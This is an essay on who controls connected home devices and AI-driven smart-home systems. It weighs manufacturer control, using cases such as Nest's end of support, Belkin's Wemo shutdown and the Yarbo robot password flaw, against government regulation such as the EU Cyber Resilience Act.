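# Who should control AI in connected devices, and how people can keep the power to override it

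## How connected devices sense, decide and act, and who can give them orders

A connected device is a physical object with a computer and a network connection, such as a car, a thermostat, a door lock or a robot vacuum cleaner. Engineers usually call these objects collectively the Internet of Things (IoT). The market research firm Transforma Insights' annual count, *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026), gives 21 billion active devices at the end of 2025, almost 60% of them consumer products. A rival firm, IoT Analytics (2026), counted 21.1 billion for the same date. Both firms sell forecasts to the industry they count, but their agreement makes the rough figure fairly reliable.

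Connected devices act on their surroundings, and someone at a distance can often change how they act. The manufacturer, the owner, other people in the house, an electricity company and a government may all want to influence what a device does. Whose instructions should take priority is a political question, but it depends on the technical question of how an order reaches the device.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016), in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, described the whole network as a single machine. Its sensors are its eyes and ears, its actuators (the parts that move, heat or switch something) are its hands and feet, and the software in between, much of it on distant servers, is its brain. He wrote that such an internet "senses, thinks, and acts", and that people were building it without realising. Unlike most robots, he noted, it has no single controller.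 He expected large corporations and governments to control parts of it and ordinary people to control small parts, and he thought nobody would be able to predict its overall behaviour. He also thought people might turn off some parts while the whole stayed on.

Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, published *The Internet in Everything: Freedom and Security in a World with No Off Switch* in 2020. In passages Hill quotes in his review, *In Everything, Freedom for Whom?*, she argues that the internet has changed from a communications system into a control system for vehicles, appliances, medical equipment and much else. An outage can now keep people from using a car or getting medical care, not just from sending messages. She also argues that technical points of control are never neutral, because people with competing interests fight over them. The book's subtitle describes the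 network better than it describes a single device, since a thermostat does have a dial and a power supply. DeNardis asks what makes it legitimate for private companies to govern such a system. Hill answers that nothing does, and he judges the record of lightly regulated innovation more harshly than she does.

### The loop, and where the deciding happens

Every connected device that acts on its surroundings runs some version of the same loop. A sensor measures something, software compares the measurement with a goal and picks an action, an actuator carries out the action, and the sensor measures again. For example, if a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the software switches the boiler on, then switches it off when the sensor reads 20. "Decide" here means only that the software selects one of the available outputs. The loop can run without anyone intervening, so a person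 who wants a different result has to change the goal, the software or the sensor reading, or cut off the actuator.

Google's Nest thermostat senses humidity, light, motion and whether anyone is in the room, as well as temperature, according to Google's *FAQs on privacy*. It uses the building's ZIP code to fetch the local weather and collects information from the heating system to determine what that system can do. When someone enters after a long absence, the software can change the setting to a preferred temperature because it assumes the person has just woken up or come home. When nobody moves, it may turn the temperature down to save energy. In both cases, the software changes the target temperature based on a guess, without anyone giving an order at that moment.

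Decisions can happen in several places at once. Software on the device handles quick, simple work, such as comparing 18 with 20, without needing a network. A home hub, a small computer in the house, can coordinate several devices. The manufacturer's cloud, servers run by the company, manages accounts, phone apps and any work that uses data from many homes. The language model that interprets a spoken request may belong to yet another company. *HearthNet* (Haddadi, 2026) presents a prototype that divides the work this way. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over several steps, run on a hub in the home and keep control of the devices there, but rely on language models hosted elsewhere for part of their reasoning.

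That division is likely to be common for a while. IoT Analytics estimates that in December 2025 fewer than 1% of connected devices contained a dedicated AI chip, although it expects the share to rise fast. The rest can run rules and small programs but generally have to send heavy AI work elsewhere.

Cloud dependence is the degree to which a device needs its maker's servers to work. Google's *Troubleshoot your Nest thermostat is offline* explains that when a Nest thermostat loses its Wi-Fi connection, the phone app can no longer control it, but the thermostat itself still sets the temperature. According to BGR's *Can You Use A Google Nest Thermostat Without Internet?*, the Nest Learning Thermostat has supported Matter since its fourth generation. This standard lets devices from different companies work together over the home's own network, even when the internet service is down. The designer's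 choice of arrangement therefore determines who can still give the device orders when the connection fails.

### One command, from the bedroom to the boiler

Suppose a person tells a smart speaker to set the heating to 21 degrees. The speaker sends the words over the internet to Google's servers, where software turns them into an instruction that names a thermostat and a number. The instruction travels back through the home router. The thermostat stores 21 as its new target temperature, compares it with the current reading and switches the boiler on. It then reports to Google that the setting has changed and the heating has started.

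Another person can undo all of this by turning the dial on the wall. The dial is a dependable override (a human order that replaces or cancels what the automated system would otherwise do) because using it requires no account, password or network. For the same reason, any guest can use it.

The account holder can change the temperature remotely by phone and add people to the household's account or remove them. Some of the account holder's choices apply to everyone who lives there. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, once a user switches a home to Gemini, Google's newer AI assistant, everyone in the home gets it at once, and compatible devices that join the home later always use it. The change therefore affects even a flatmate who never agreed to it. The sensors also pick up a visitor's movements as readily as the owner's.

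As the manufacturer, Google can intervene at almost every stage after the spoken command, because it runs the servers and writes the software. Its most powerful tool is the remote update, a change to a device's software sent over the network after sale. Owners might welcome such updates. For example, Google pooled light and temperature readings from many customers' thermostats and found that direct sunlight made the devices register a room as warmer than it was, which a single household could hardly have worked out from its own thermostat. Google then introduced a feature called Sunblock to correct the error.

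Software updates can also give a new party influence over a device. Google's *Nest thermostat software update history* lists a service called Rush Hour Rewards among the additions made after April 2013, more than a year after the thermostat went on sale. The thermostat saves energy at times of peak demand, and the customer earns a reward through certain electricity companies that take part. The electricity company's influence rests on a contract with the customer, but the contract could not have affected the thermostat without the new software.

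Governments seldom send instructions directly to connected devices such as thermostats. Instead, they direct the companies and people who can, under rules that vary by place. For example, Google warns owners of its cameras that, depending on where they live, they may need consent before scanning visitors' faces. Governments also have an interest in what the devices record. DeNardis argues, in a passage Hill quotes, that private surveillance made mass government surveillance possible.

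An intruder needs only a security flaw to get into a connected device. O'Connor, who reviewed DeNardis's book for the London School of Economics, repeats its story of hackers who got into a casino's network through a fish tank with a Wi-Fi connection. The casino may never have thought of the tank as a computer. A badly protected device can thus give a stranger a route to other machines, even when the makers of those machines did nothing wrong.

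### Five powers inside the word "control"

People who argue about who controls a device often have different abilities in mind. It helps to separate five:

- **Setting goals:** choosing what the device tries to achieve, such as 21 degrees by seven in the morning.
- **Changing software:** altering how the device pursues its goals, and which goals it will accept at all.
- **Reading data:** seeing what the sensors record and what the device has done.
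- **Stopping the device:** ending an action without putting another in its place.
- **Answering for harm:** paying, repairing or facing a penalty when the device injures someone or fails them.

The first four are practical abilities, and having one is different from having the legal authority to use it. An intruder may have the ability without the authority, while an owner may have full title to an object but no way to change its software. Hill reports DeNardis's observation that intellectual property rights let manufacturers control the flow of data from an object even after someone has bought it outright. The power to change software outranks the power to set goals, because whoever writes the next version can add a goal, remove one or disconnect the app through which the owner sets them.

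Google visibly separated these powers when it ended support for the first two generations of its thermostat on 25 October 2025. The devices dated from 2011 to 2014, and Google said it was ending support because such early hardware was becoming harder to update. Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* and Android Authority's *Google pulled the plug on old Nest thermostats* (2025) together show who held each practical power before and after.

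| Power | With Google's support | After support ended |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Anyone at the dial; the account holder by phone or voice; Google's features that respond to people leaving and returning | Anyone at the dial, who can still edit the schedule there |
| Changing software | Google | Google sends no more updates; owners can install unofficial software |
| Reading data | Google; the account holder through the app | Google still receives diagnostic logs; the owner has the display on the wall |
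| Stopping the heating | Anyone at the dial; the account holder remotely; a linked Nest smoke alarm in an emergency | Anyone at the dial |

Google thus stopped maintaining the devices but kept receiving data from them. The security researcher Cody Kociemba noticed this while building No Longer Evil, free software that restores remote control to the old thermostats. He had copied the interface of Google's servers, and customers' logs began pouring in to him until he turned the reports off. Whoever ran the server that received the logs could read them. Kociemba found that they recorded manual temperature changes, whether a person was in the room and when sunlight would reach the device. Google replied that the logs are not tied to a specific user account and that owners can stop them by disconnecting the thermostat from Wi-Fi. This works, but the owner has to give up the network connection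 altogether. Kociemba objected that Google could no longer use the information to help the customers it came from.

Owners who install his software regain some power to change how the device works, but they also risk breaking it. Engadget's *Don't throw away your old, unsupported Nest gadgets* warns that a failed installation can brick the thermostat, so that even the dial stops working, which could be dangerous in freezing or very hot weather.

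If that happened and someone was harmed, it would be unclear who was liable, because Google had withdrawn, Kociemba had given the software away, and the owner had pressed the button. DeNardis calls liability an area in need of regulatory clarity. Hill compares the problem to cars, where people expect drivers to check the tyre pressure but not the engineering of the brakes, for which the manufacturer is liable. The comparison works well for a thermostat that Google still maintains, but it helps less when the maker has stopped repairing the software and the owner, until Kociemba's project, had no practical way to repair it.

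### What AI adds to older automation

A mechanical thermostat controlled the heating with a strip of metal that bent as it warmed, and anyone who knew the setting could predict what it would do. A device that learns is harder to predict from its setting. The Nest thermostat built schedules from its users' habits before language models reached the home. *Trust Your Memory* (2026), a study of smart-home control, tests whether AI models can turn what they remember about a user, which earlier systems treated as background, into correct device commands. A preference used this way becomes a standing goal, and a user who wants to change it has to know that the system has stored it.

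A company can also replace the software that interprets orders after it sells a device. Google will replace its older Assistant with Gemini on smart speakers and displays on 2 August 2027, according to Engadget's *Google is finally retiring the Nest app early next year* (2026). The change is free, and Google promises that every device it supports today will keep working with the updated services. But Fakti's *Google to discontinue its apps for home devices* reports that owners who decline Gemini will be unable to use their speakers and displays after that date.

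People can also give orders in ordinary language that leave more to interpret than "Set the heating to 21". According to heise online's *Major remodelling of Google Home*, Gemini is meant to accept a request to make the house look occupied if it is empty at night. The software then has to work out which lights to turn on, when and for how long. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) uses the complaint that a room feels stuffy to show how an agent might choose changes in airflow and temperature. This gives people who could never have programmed a schedule more power over their homes, but they also hand over part of the power to set goals, because the software has to fill in whatever a vague request leaves out.

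Researchers have begun to write rules for that gap. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in smart homes, instructs the AI assistant to act at once when the context points to a single device, function and setting, and to ask one clarifying question when several readings are reasonable. The assistant must not assume that a request covers every device of a type unless the user says so. Such rules still depend on the model following them. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists the non-deterministic nature of language models as one cause of unreliable device control, because the same sentence can produce different commands at different times. The system in that paper breaks a request into smaller tasks, then stores and reuses them so that a familiar request needs fewer fresh interpretations. Haddadi's prototype adds a check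 between the model and the device. An agent needs temporary permission before it can operate anything, and the system rejects a stale or unauthorised command before the device acts on it.

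## The case for leaving control with manufacturers

Someone has to write checks like the one in Haddadi's prototype and repair them when they fail. For most connected devices that is the manufacturer, the company that makes the device or sells it under its name. The argument for leaving control there has four premises:

1. The manufacturer knows the system better than anyone else.
2. A fault in one device is often a fault in every device of that model, so someone must be able to repair all of them at once.
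3. Most owners will not maintain the software themselves.
4. Customers will stop buying from manufacturers that treat them badly.

On this view, manufacturers should keep the power to change a device's software, and to stop the device if necessary, without asking the owner each time. The reasons for giving them that power are their superior knowledge, their ability to repair a whole fleet, and owners' neglect. Only the claim about customers gives a reason to trust manufacturers with it, so the case depends heavily on that claim.

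### What the manufacturer knows

It is hard to dispute that manufacturers generally know more about their devices than owners or repairers do. Their engineers wrote the software and can compare thousands of devices, which is how Google found that sunlight was making its thermostats misread the temperature. An owner sees only one device, and even a skilled repairer has to work out by testing what those engineers can look up.

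The case of Yarbo, a company that sells robots for mowing lawns, blowing leaves and clearing snow, suggests that this knowledge does little to guarantee security. In May 2026 the German security researcher Andreas Makris published a report on the remote access that Yarbo had built into its machines so that its engineers could diagnose faults. Every machine had the same root password, which gives full control over a computer's operating system. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, Makris could take control of more than 11,000 robots around the world. He could look through their cameras, read their locations and drive them around their owners' gardens. One journalist let Makris run him over with a mower to show that a hacker could get past the safety mechanisms.

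TechSpot reports that Makris could restart a robot while its owner had the emergency shutdown switched on. So a stranger in another country could cancel the owner's override.

Owners had no lasting way to fix this, according to two accounts that differ in detail. TechSpot reports that if owners changed the password or removed the remote-access software, the next firmware update (an update to the device's built-in software) restored the original password and the software. NIST's *CVE-2026-7414 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, states that users of firmware version 2.3.9 cannot change or remove the built-in credentials at all. That wording comes from a group called Austin Hackers Anonymous, and NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, had not yet added its own assessment.

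Yarbo (2026) accepted the core findings as accurate in a public statement signed by its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann, and blamed "historical design choices". Kohlmann defended the mechanism that restored deleted files as a reliability measure to stop anyone from deleting or corrupting critical files by accident. That reason is plausible, but it means the engineers had treated the owner's changes as damage.

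Yarbo's staff presumably knew about the shared password, since someone there had chosen it, but they lacked a reason to treat it as urgent. Makris, an outsider, gave them one. According to TechSpot, he went public because the company's first replies to him were dismissive. So a manufacturer's greater knowledge protects owners only if someone else can inspect the product and make the company act on the findings.

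Manufacturers also cannot know everything that each household relies on a device for, even if they understand how it works. In 2014 Nest, then owned by Google, bought Revolv, which made a hub connecting lights, garage doors, motion sensors and thermostats from different companies. Nest shut the service down in May 2016. *Regulation through “bricking”* (Tusikov, 2019) quotes a customer who was about to lose his garden lighting, his motion-activated security lights and a homemade system for deterring burglars while he was on holiday.

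### Repairing a whole fleet at once

Yarbo's response is also good evidence for the claim about fleet-wide repair. Within days of Makris's report, the company had disabled its remote diagnostic connections and reset the root passwords. In a later update, it replaced the shared credentials that the robots used to connect to its servers with separate ones for each robot. The owners of 11,000 machines in more than 30 countries could not have organised this among themselves, and many of them had probably never heard of Makris. A slower repair would have given less scrupulous people more time to exploit the flaw after it became public.

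The Samsung Galaxy Note 7 is a stronger example, although a phone is not a typical connected device. In the summer of 2016, customers reported that these phones were overheating, catching fire and sometimes exploding because of a badly designed battery. Tusikov, who generally criticizes manufacturers' power, treats the response as a legitimate use of it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a formal recall, and more than 90% of the affected phones were returned. Samsung then sent the remaining phones in the US an update that stopped them from charging and from working as mobile devices. Some owners had evidently decided to keep a phone that might catch fire, which also endangered people nearby.

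A manufacturer can fix a software fault remotely instead of disabling the device, as the robotaxi company Waymo does in its software recalls. It can also improve a device that has no fault. As Hurricane Irma approached the United States in 2017, Tesla remotely increased the battery capacity of its cars in Florida so that people could drive further before recharging. Tusikov counts this as a benefit, and it could hardly have reached drivers in time any other way. But the extra capacity expired several weeks later for everyone who did not pay to keep it. The batteries must already have been able to hold the additional charge, since Tesla had sent only software.

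The main objection to central repair is that it gives attackers a central target. Yernar Yeleuov, a cybersecurity engineer at Astana IT University, says in Qazinform's *You bought it, but do you control it* (2026) that if the vulnerability is in the manufacturer's servers and not in a single car, "the entire fleet is at risk at once". Makris's access to the Yarbo robots is an example of this risk.

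I don't want to overstate this objection, though, because Yarbo's own solution partly answers it.

 

Giving each robot its own credentials meant that no single credential could unlock the whole fleet, but still let the company repair every robot. The update server remains a target. Yeleuov would limit the damage by isolating a car's brakes and steering from its entertainment system and outside connections, so that an intruder in one group of systems could not reach the other.

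### Owners who do not update

Tusikov accepts that customers may not reliably install updates and that automatic updates are a convenient and efficient way to keep devices secure. She gives no figure for how many people neglect updates, but the claim fits ordinary experience, since few people want to maintain household devices such as light bulbs.

Updates should therefore install automatically unless the owner objects. Manufacturers have generally claimed more control than that. Nest told customers in its licence agreement, as Tusikov quotes it, that if they did not want automatic updates, "your remedy is to stop using the Product". It also treated continued use as consent. The risk that owners will neglect updates is a poor justification for these terms, since a customer who refuses an update is plainly paying attention.

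Manufacturers can also use the channel that delivers security fixes to impose other demands. The speaker company Sonos announced in 2017 that if customers declined its new privacy policy, their sound systems might "cease to function". Even if people are bad at installing security fixes, that is no reason to make them accept new terms for the use of their data.

Yarbo handled refusal better after its embarrassment over a security flaw. It asked owners to connect their robots to the internet long enough to receive the security update, and told them they could otherwise keep the machines offline without affecting the warranty. Some owners will never reconnect, so their robots will keep the flaw, but a robot that stays offline is much harder for a stranger to reach.

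The comparison between careless owners and careful manufacturers also assumes that manufacturers keep maintaining their products, but many do not say how long they will. In September and October 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, checked the web pages of 184 connected products, from door locks and smoke detectors to blood glucose monitors. According to the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), 163 of the pages (88.6%) did not disclose how long the product would receive software updates. When staff searched Google, they found no answer for 124 of the products (67.4%).

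The staff spent no more than three minutes on each page and did not open linked manuals or terms of use. For 30 of the products, the information was elsewhere on the manufacturer's site. The study is therefore a better measure of what an ordinary shopper is likely to find than of what companies have published. The disclosures the staff did find were not always reliable. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but the manufacturers' support pages gave an end date of 2028 for one device and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

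### Whether customers can punish a bad manufacturer

Customers can avoid manufacturers that abandon their products only if they can tell which ones those are before buying. The FTC's findings are therefore a serious problem for the argument, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is partly an attempt to solve that problem by law. The services withdrawn in the past few years illustrate the information customers lacked.

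On 31 January 2026 the electronics company Belkin ended the app and cloud services for most of its Wemo products, including smart plugs, light switches, heaters and a baby monitor. 9to5Mac's *PSA* (2026) lists 27 affected models and when Belkin last sold each one. Belkin stopped selling the oldest in August 2015 and the newest, a smart plug, in November 2023. Someone who bought one of the last of those plugs could use its app for a little over two years. Belkin offered partial refunds for products still under warranty, but AppleInsider found that only two models were likely to qualify.

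Products that owners had already connected to HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, kept working through it. So did four Wemo products that use Thread, a wireless standard that lets devices in a home communicate directly. In both cases, a phone or hub sends commands to the device over the home's own network, so the commands never needed Belkin's servers. However, AppleInsider warned owners to complete the HomeKit set-up before the deadline, and Tom's Guide's *What happens to your smart home devices when the company vanishes* (2026) reports that owners could not configure the devices again afterwards. A plug that lost its settings in February might therefore be permanently unusable, even though its hardware still worked.

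The older Nest thermostats fared better when Google withdrew support in October 2025, because they stored their schedules and had a dial. Google told owners that existing schedules would continue without interruption. But it said its smoke alarms could no longer shut off the heating in an emergency, because that link had also depended on the connected service. This may have been the most important loss, though few people would have noticed it.

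Google offered American owners $130 off its newest thermostat, which cost $279.99. In Europe, where it had decided to stop launching thermostats, it offered half-price starter kits from another company, Tado. These were decent offers for devices more than a decade old. But the argument relies on customers punishing a manufacturer that ends support, and Americans who accepted the offer bought another Google product instead.

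Market discipline is harder to rely on when a manufacturer has closed, because customers can no longer take their business away from it. Neato, which made robot vacuum cleaners, stopped operating in May 2023. Its parent company, Vorwerk, kept the cloud services running for a time and then phased them out from October 2025, as Tom's Guide reports, which left owners without app control.

Reputation has some effect. The top commenter under 9to5Mac's article tells readers never to buy Wemo hardware again, and also mentions Google's treatment of its thermostats. But Belkin had stopped selling all the affected models by then. Yarbo is the better example because it still had robots to sell when it went from dismissing Makris to apologising publicly. It did so only after a report was published and a journalist had ended up under a mower. A company that quietly shortens its support period is unlikely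 to attract the same attention.

Switching products can be difficult. Tusikov points out that looking for an alternative takes time and money, and that a rival can introduce the same terms later. In some product categories, versions without a network connection are becoming hard to find. Schulz and Dankert (2016), in *‘Governance by Things’ as a challenge to regulation by law*, add that digital markets tend to become dominated by a few companies, so a company can have a large market share even if its customers are dissatisfied. They warn that this tendency might spread to connected devices.

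### Rules that carry themselves out

Tusikov thinks that manufacturers act as a sort of government as well as maintaining their products. She uses the term "regulation by bricking" for a company deliberately impairing a product's software so that the product works less well or not at all. Bricking usually means making a device permanently useless, but her term also covers partial impairment and the withdrawal of a service the device needs.

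Tusikov calls this regulation because the company both makes the rules and enforces them. It writes a licence agreement, monitors how customers use the product, decides whether they have broken the agreement and can then disable the device. Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, reserved the right to remove access to its service at any time, without notice and at its sole discretion. She concludes that manufacturers have an unfair capacity to impose their policies "unilaterally, automatically, and remotely".

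Schulz and Dankert, two German legal scholars, use seat belts to explain what is new about such rules. A law can require drivers to wear them, and the police can fine those who do not, but a driver can still break the law and argue about it afterwards. A car that won't start until the belt is fastened removes that choice and enforces the rule before the driver can argue against it. Schulz and Dankert call this "governance by things", meaning that software now limits what people can do in the physical world, as it already did online.

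Many people would consider it an improvement if cars refused to start until seat belts were fastened. However, a rule can have exceptions that nobody planned for. A judge interprets a law in light of the facts and can find that it should not apply to a case lawmakers never considered, but software follows the instructions it has. Schulz and Dankert mention an automated credit system that turned down a former head of the US Federal Reserve when he tried to refinance his mortgage, although his fees for a few speeches would have paid for the house. He presumably had other ways to raise money, but someone whose car will not start in an emergency may have no time to find another way to leave.

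Schulz and Dankert also examine the legal basis for the manufacturer's authority. German courts have allowed operators of online forums to exclude people who break their terms of use, on the theory that an operator has "domestic authority", like a householder who can tell a guest to leave. If courts applied the same reasoning to a smart home, the owner would have to follow the rules of whoever designed its software. Schulz and Dankert think the reasoning has some merit where buyers can choose between products, but much less where one company dominates the market.

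The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain anticipated much of this in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He described appliances that remain "tethered" to their manufacturer after sale, and called the ability to police every user through that connection "perfect enforcement". In one of his examples, which Tusikov retells, TiVo sued the satellite television company EchoStar for patent infringement, and in 2006 a Texas court ordered EchoStar to disable digital video recorders that customers already had in their homes. The recorders survived because the litigation continued until the companies settled in 2011. Customers had nearly lost them over a dispute they had no part in. A court had at least heard the arguments, which did not happen for Revolv's customers ten years later.

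More recently, an engineer claims that his iLife robot vacuum was remotely disabled after he blocked the data it was sending out. This rests on his own account, and a device that depends on its maker's servers might also stop because it can't reach them, which can look the same from the outside. If he is right, the company disabled his vacuum in response to a choice he made about privacy. If the cause was only cloud dependence, he still lost the use of his vacuum because he refused to share data, even though nobody chose to disable it.

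### Repair and disabling

Manufacturers have reasonable replies to at least some of this. They pay for servers and engineers every year, while the customer has usually paid once. Tom's Guide's *Belkin is killing off a bunch of Wemo smart home devices* says companies usually end support because they decide it is no longer worth the expense. Updates can also become harder to produce as hardware ages, which was Google's explanation for the thermostats. It is unreasonable to expect any company to maintain a coffee maker for ever.

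Security is a stronger argument for manufacturer control. A device that no longer receives updates may keep its flaws, as Qazinform notes, and attackers can exploit them. They can also use a hijacked device to get into other people's machines, so a manufacturer that leaves thousands of unsupported devices connected to the internet puts strangers at risk as well as its customers. Manufacturers also argue that they need to monitor devices to detect malicious software.

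These are good reasons to end a cloud service on a published date, and perhaps to disconnect a vulnerable device from the internet, but not to disable basic functions such as turning on a light from its switch. The Nest thermostats and the Wemo products on HomeKit kept their basic functions after the manufacturers withdrew support, without needing the manufacturers' servers. The hub that Nest switched off in 2016 had no such fallback. Nest offered refunds and the FTC took no enforcement action, but the agency warned Nest that disabling the hubs could have amounted to an "unjustified, substantial consumer injury" that customers could not reasonably avoid.

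Disabling a device is sometimes right. The Galaxy Note 7's battery was dangerous, so disconnecting the phone from a network would not have helped, and a public authority had already announced a recall. Locking a stolen phone is also right, because the owner wants it locked. Yeleuov distinguishes protective measures like these from commercial restrictions on repairs or features. Even for protective measures, he wants companies to notify people when they act remotely and to offer an accessible way to appeal against a mistaken block. He also says that a command to immobilise a car should never stop a moving one.

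The premises about knowledge, fleets and neglectful owners support a power to repair, and the Yarbo robots would be more dangerous today if nobody had held it. They don't justify disabling a working device because the manufacturer has bought a competitor, discontinued a product line or met a customer who won't share data. Defending those shutdowns would depend on the argument's weakest premise, that customers can punish abuse. A manufacturer that can repair a device by remote update can usually shut it down the same way, so any limit on when it may do so has to come from outside the company.

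## The case for control by governments

Governments are the obvious candidates to limit manufacturers' power, because they can fine a company or keep its products off the market. One influential argument that they should do so starts with an attack on 21 October 2016. Someone took over a huge number of insecure webcams, digital video recorders and home routers and used them to overwhelm Dyn, a company that many large websites depended on. Twitter, Reddit and Netflix went offline. The recorders presumably kept recording, so most owners would have had no idea their devices were involved.

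Schneier, in *Security and the Internet of Things*, argued in 2017 that the market could not fix this "because neither the buyer nor the seller cares". His argument runs as follows:

1. An insecure device can harm people who neither made it nor bought it.
2. The buyer does not bear that harm, so the buyer will not pay extra to prevent it.
3. The seller does not bear it either, and gains no sales by preventing it.
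4. Sellers will therefore go on making insecure devices until someone compels them to stop.
5. Only governments can do that for a whole market.

Economists call this kind of harm an external cost, meaning that it falls on people other than the buyer and seller. Schneier compares it to "invisible pollution".

### Testing the argument from external cost

The argument fits the 2016 attack well. The owner of a webcam gains nothing from paying more for one that can't attack Twitter, and Twitter could hardly pay all those strangers to buy better webcams. The claim that sellers don't care is too strong for the industry as a whole, since Schneier himself says that Microsoft, Apple and Google employ large security teams and compete partly on security. But he thinks makers of recorders and routers earn too little per device to pay for such teams. He wrote in 2017 that the only way to update a vulnerable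 recorder was to throw it away and buy a new one.

Other security failures fit the argument less well. When Makris gained access to the cameras on Yarbo's robots, the people most exposed were the owners, who might well have chosen another product if they had known. *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* (Chiara, 2025) describes this as a separate problem, in which buyers cannot judge how secure a product is and so don't reward companies that make secure ones. An accurate label might solve that problem, but it would do much less about external cost, because a buyer who knew that a webcam could be used to attack strangers would still have no selfish reason to pay more for a secure one.

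Nobody seems to know how large the external cost is. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2022 proposal for a device-security law cites an estimate that cybercrime cost the world €5.5 trillion a year by 2021. That figure covers all cybercrime, so it is a poor guide to the harm that insecure household devices do to strangers.

Even if the external cost is large, courts could make manufacturers pay for the harm, which would give them a reason to prevent it without officials having to write detailed technical rules. But the victim of an attack by thousands of webcams would have to establish whose products took part and how much damage each did, then pursue companies that might have no assets in the country. Rules that apply before sale avoid this difficulty, because the authorities can act against whoever imports the device.

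Governments might also do worse than the market. Schneier himself notes that some medical systems could not receive security patches because a patch would have invalidated their government approval. He accepts that officials lack expertise and that an industry may capture its regulator. But he argues that governments will step in after a disaster anyway, so the choice is between "smarter government involvement and stupider government involvement". His prediction that governments would step in has proved fairly accurate in Europe, where lawmakers acted without waiting for the fatal disaster he feared, and less accurate in the United States.

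The argument therefore supports minimum security standards, at least for devices that can harm strangers. Governments also decide which companies may sell connected devices, and sometimes send commands to devices already in use. Those powers need separate justifications because they address hostile foreign states and dangerous drivers rather than careless manufacturers.

### Rules for how companies build devices

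Schneier wanted the United States to create a single new agency because separate agencies regulate cars, aircraft, medical devices and radio equipment, even though all of these are now computers. The European Union instead wrote one set of rules for most connected products, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), and left enforcement to national authorities. The act covers hardware and software that connects directly or indirectly to another device or a network. It also covers a manufacturer's cloud services if a device needs them to function. As Chiara notes, it excludes motor vehicles and medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

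The Act cites costs to both "users and society" as its reason, so its justification rests on buyers' ignorance as well as external cost. It requires manufacturers to minimise the harm their products do to services that other devices or networks provide, which directly addresses Schneier's complaint. Manufacturers must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, choose secure default settings and give ordinary consumers free security updates.

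Some of the requirements would also restrain the conduct that Tusikov criticised. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, the European Union requires manufacturers to switch them on by default but let owners postpone them or opt out clearly and easily. Manufacturers must also keep security updates separate from changes to a product's functions where this is technically feasible, so an owner could accept a security fix without accepting other changes. The opt-out conflicts somewhat with the external-cost argument, because an owner who refuses updates may leave strangers exposed. It is probably still the right choice, because few people change default settings and those who do may have a good reason.

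Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see, at the time of purchase, the month and year when this support ends, information that FTC staff could not find on most of the pages they checked.

However, the duty during the support period is to deal with security flaws, and it doesn't clearly oblige a manufacturer to keep a cloud service running. A company that closed an app as early as Belkin did might argue that it was still complying if it kept fixing flaws. The Act does require manufacturers to protect a product's basic functions, but the wording seems to be about attacks and other incidents, not business decisions. A manufacturer that is about to close, as Neato did, has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. Schneier proposed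 stronger protections. Devices would keep some minimal functions without the internet, and companies would deposit their code with a third party in case they went out of business.

The Act entered into force in December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before that date are exempt from those duties unless they are substantially modified. A webcam sold in 2026 may therefore never have to meet the new requirements, even if it stays online for ten years.

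The duty to report began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and it does cover older products, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the national incident response team that received the report may tell them.

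These reports go through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), manufacturers have to type each notification into a web form, and the platform does not yet accept voluntary reports. A researcher like Makris therefore can't use it. His private warning to Yarbo probably would not have triggered the 24-hour deadline, because the duty to report concerns flaws that malicious attackers have already exploited. Manufacturers will have to have a proper process for handling such warnings when the rest of the Act applies in 2027.

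Chiara reports that manufacturers may assess products in the default category themselves, while door locks, baby monitors and alarms face stricter procedures. The Commission expects the default category to include the vast majority of products. How reliable manufacturers' declarations are depends on how well they are checked. The European Union gives national authorities some ways to check, including coordinated inspections in which officials may buy products under a cover identity. Breaches of the main security duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is unclear how often authorities will use these powers, because the main duties do not yet apply.

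The United Kingdom acted sooner but requires less. Its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024. It bans universal default passwords, which targets practices like Yarbo's shared password. It also makes manufacturers publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. But the law sets no minimum length for that period, so a manufacturer can comply by publishing a very short one. Publishing the period helps buyers who read it, but it doesn't help other people whom the device later harms.

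The US federal government has relied on a voluntary label. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the Cyber Trust Mark, which would show shoppers that a device meets certain security standards, and the White House launched it in January 2025. The FCC then investigated the Chinese ties of UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead the programme, and UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025. Even a fully working label would mostly just inform buyers. The manufacturers of the least secure devices have the least reason to apply for it, and they could still sell their cheap webcams without it.

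### Decisions about who may sell devices

A device can meet every requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act and still worry a government. If the manufacturer can update the device remotely, a foreign state with power over that company might order it to disable the device. Good security can make this harder to prevent, since it keeps out everyone except the manufacturer. The Act largely leaves this matter aside, but it allows member states to restrict suppliers on "non-technical" grounds.

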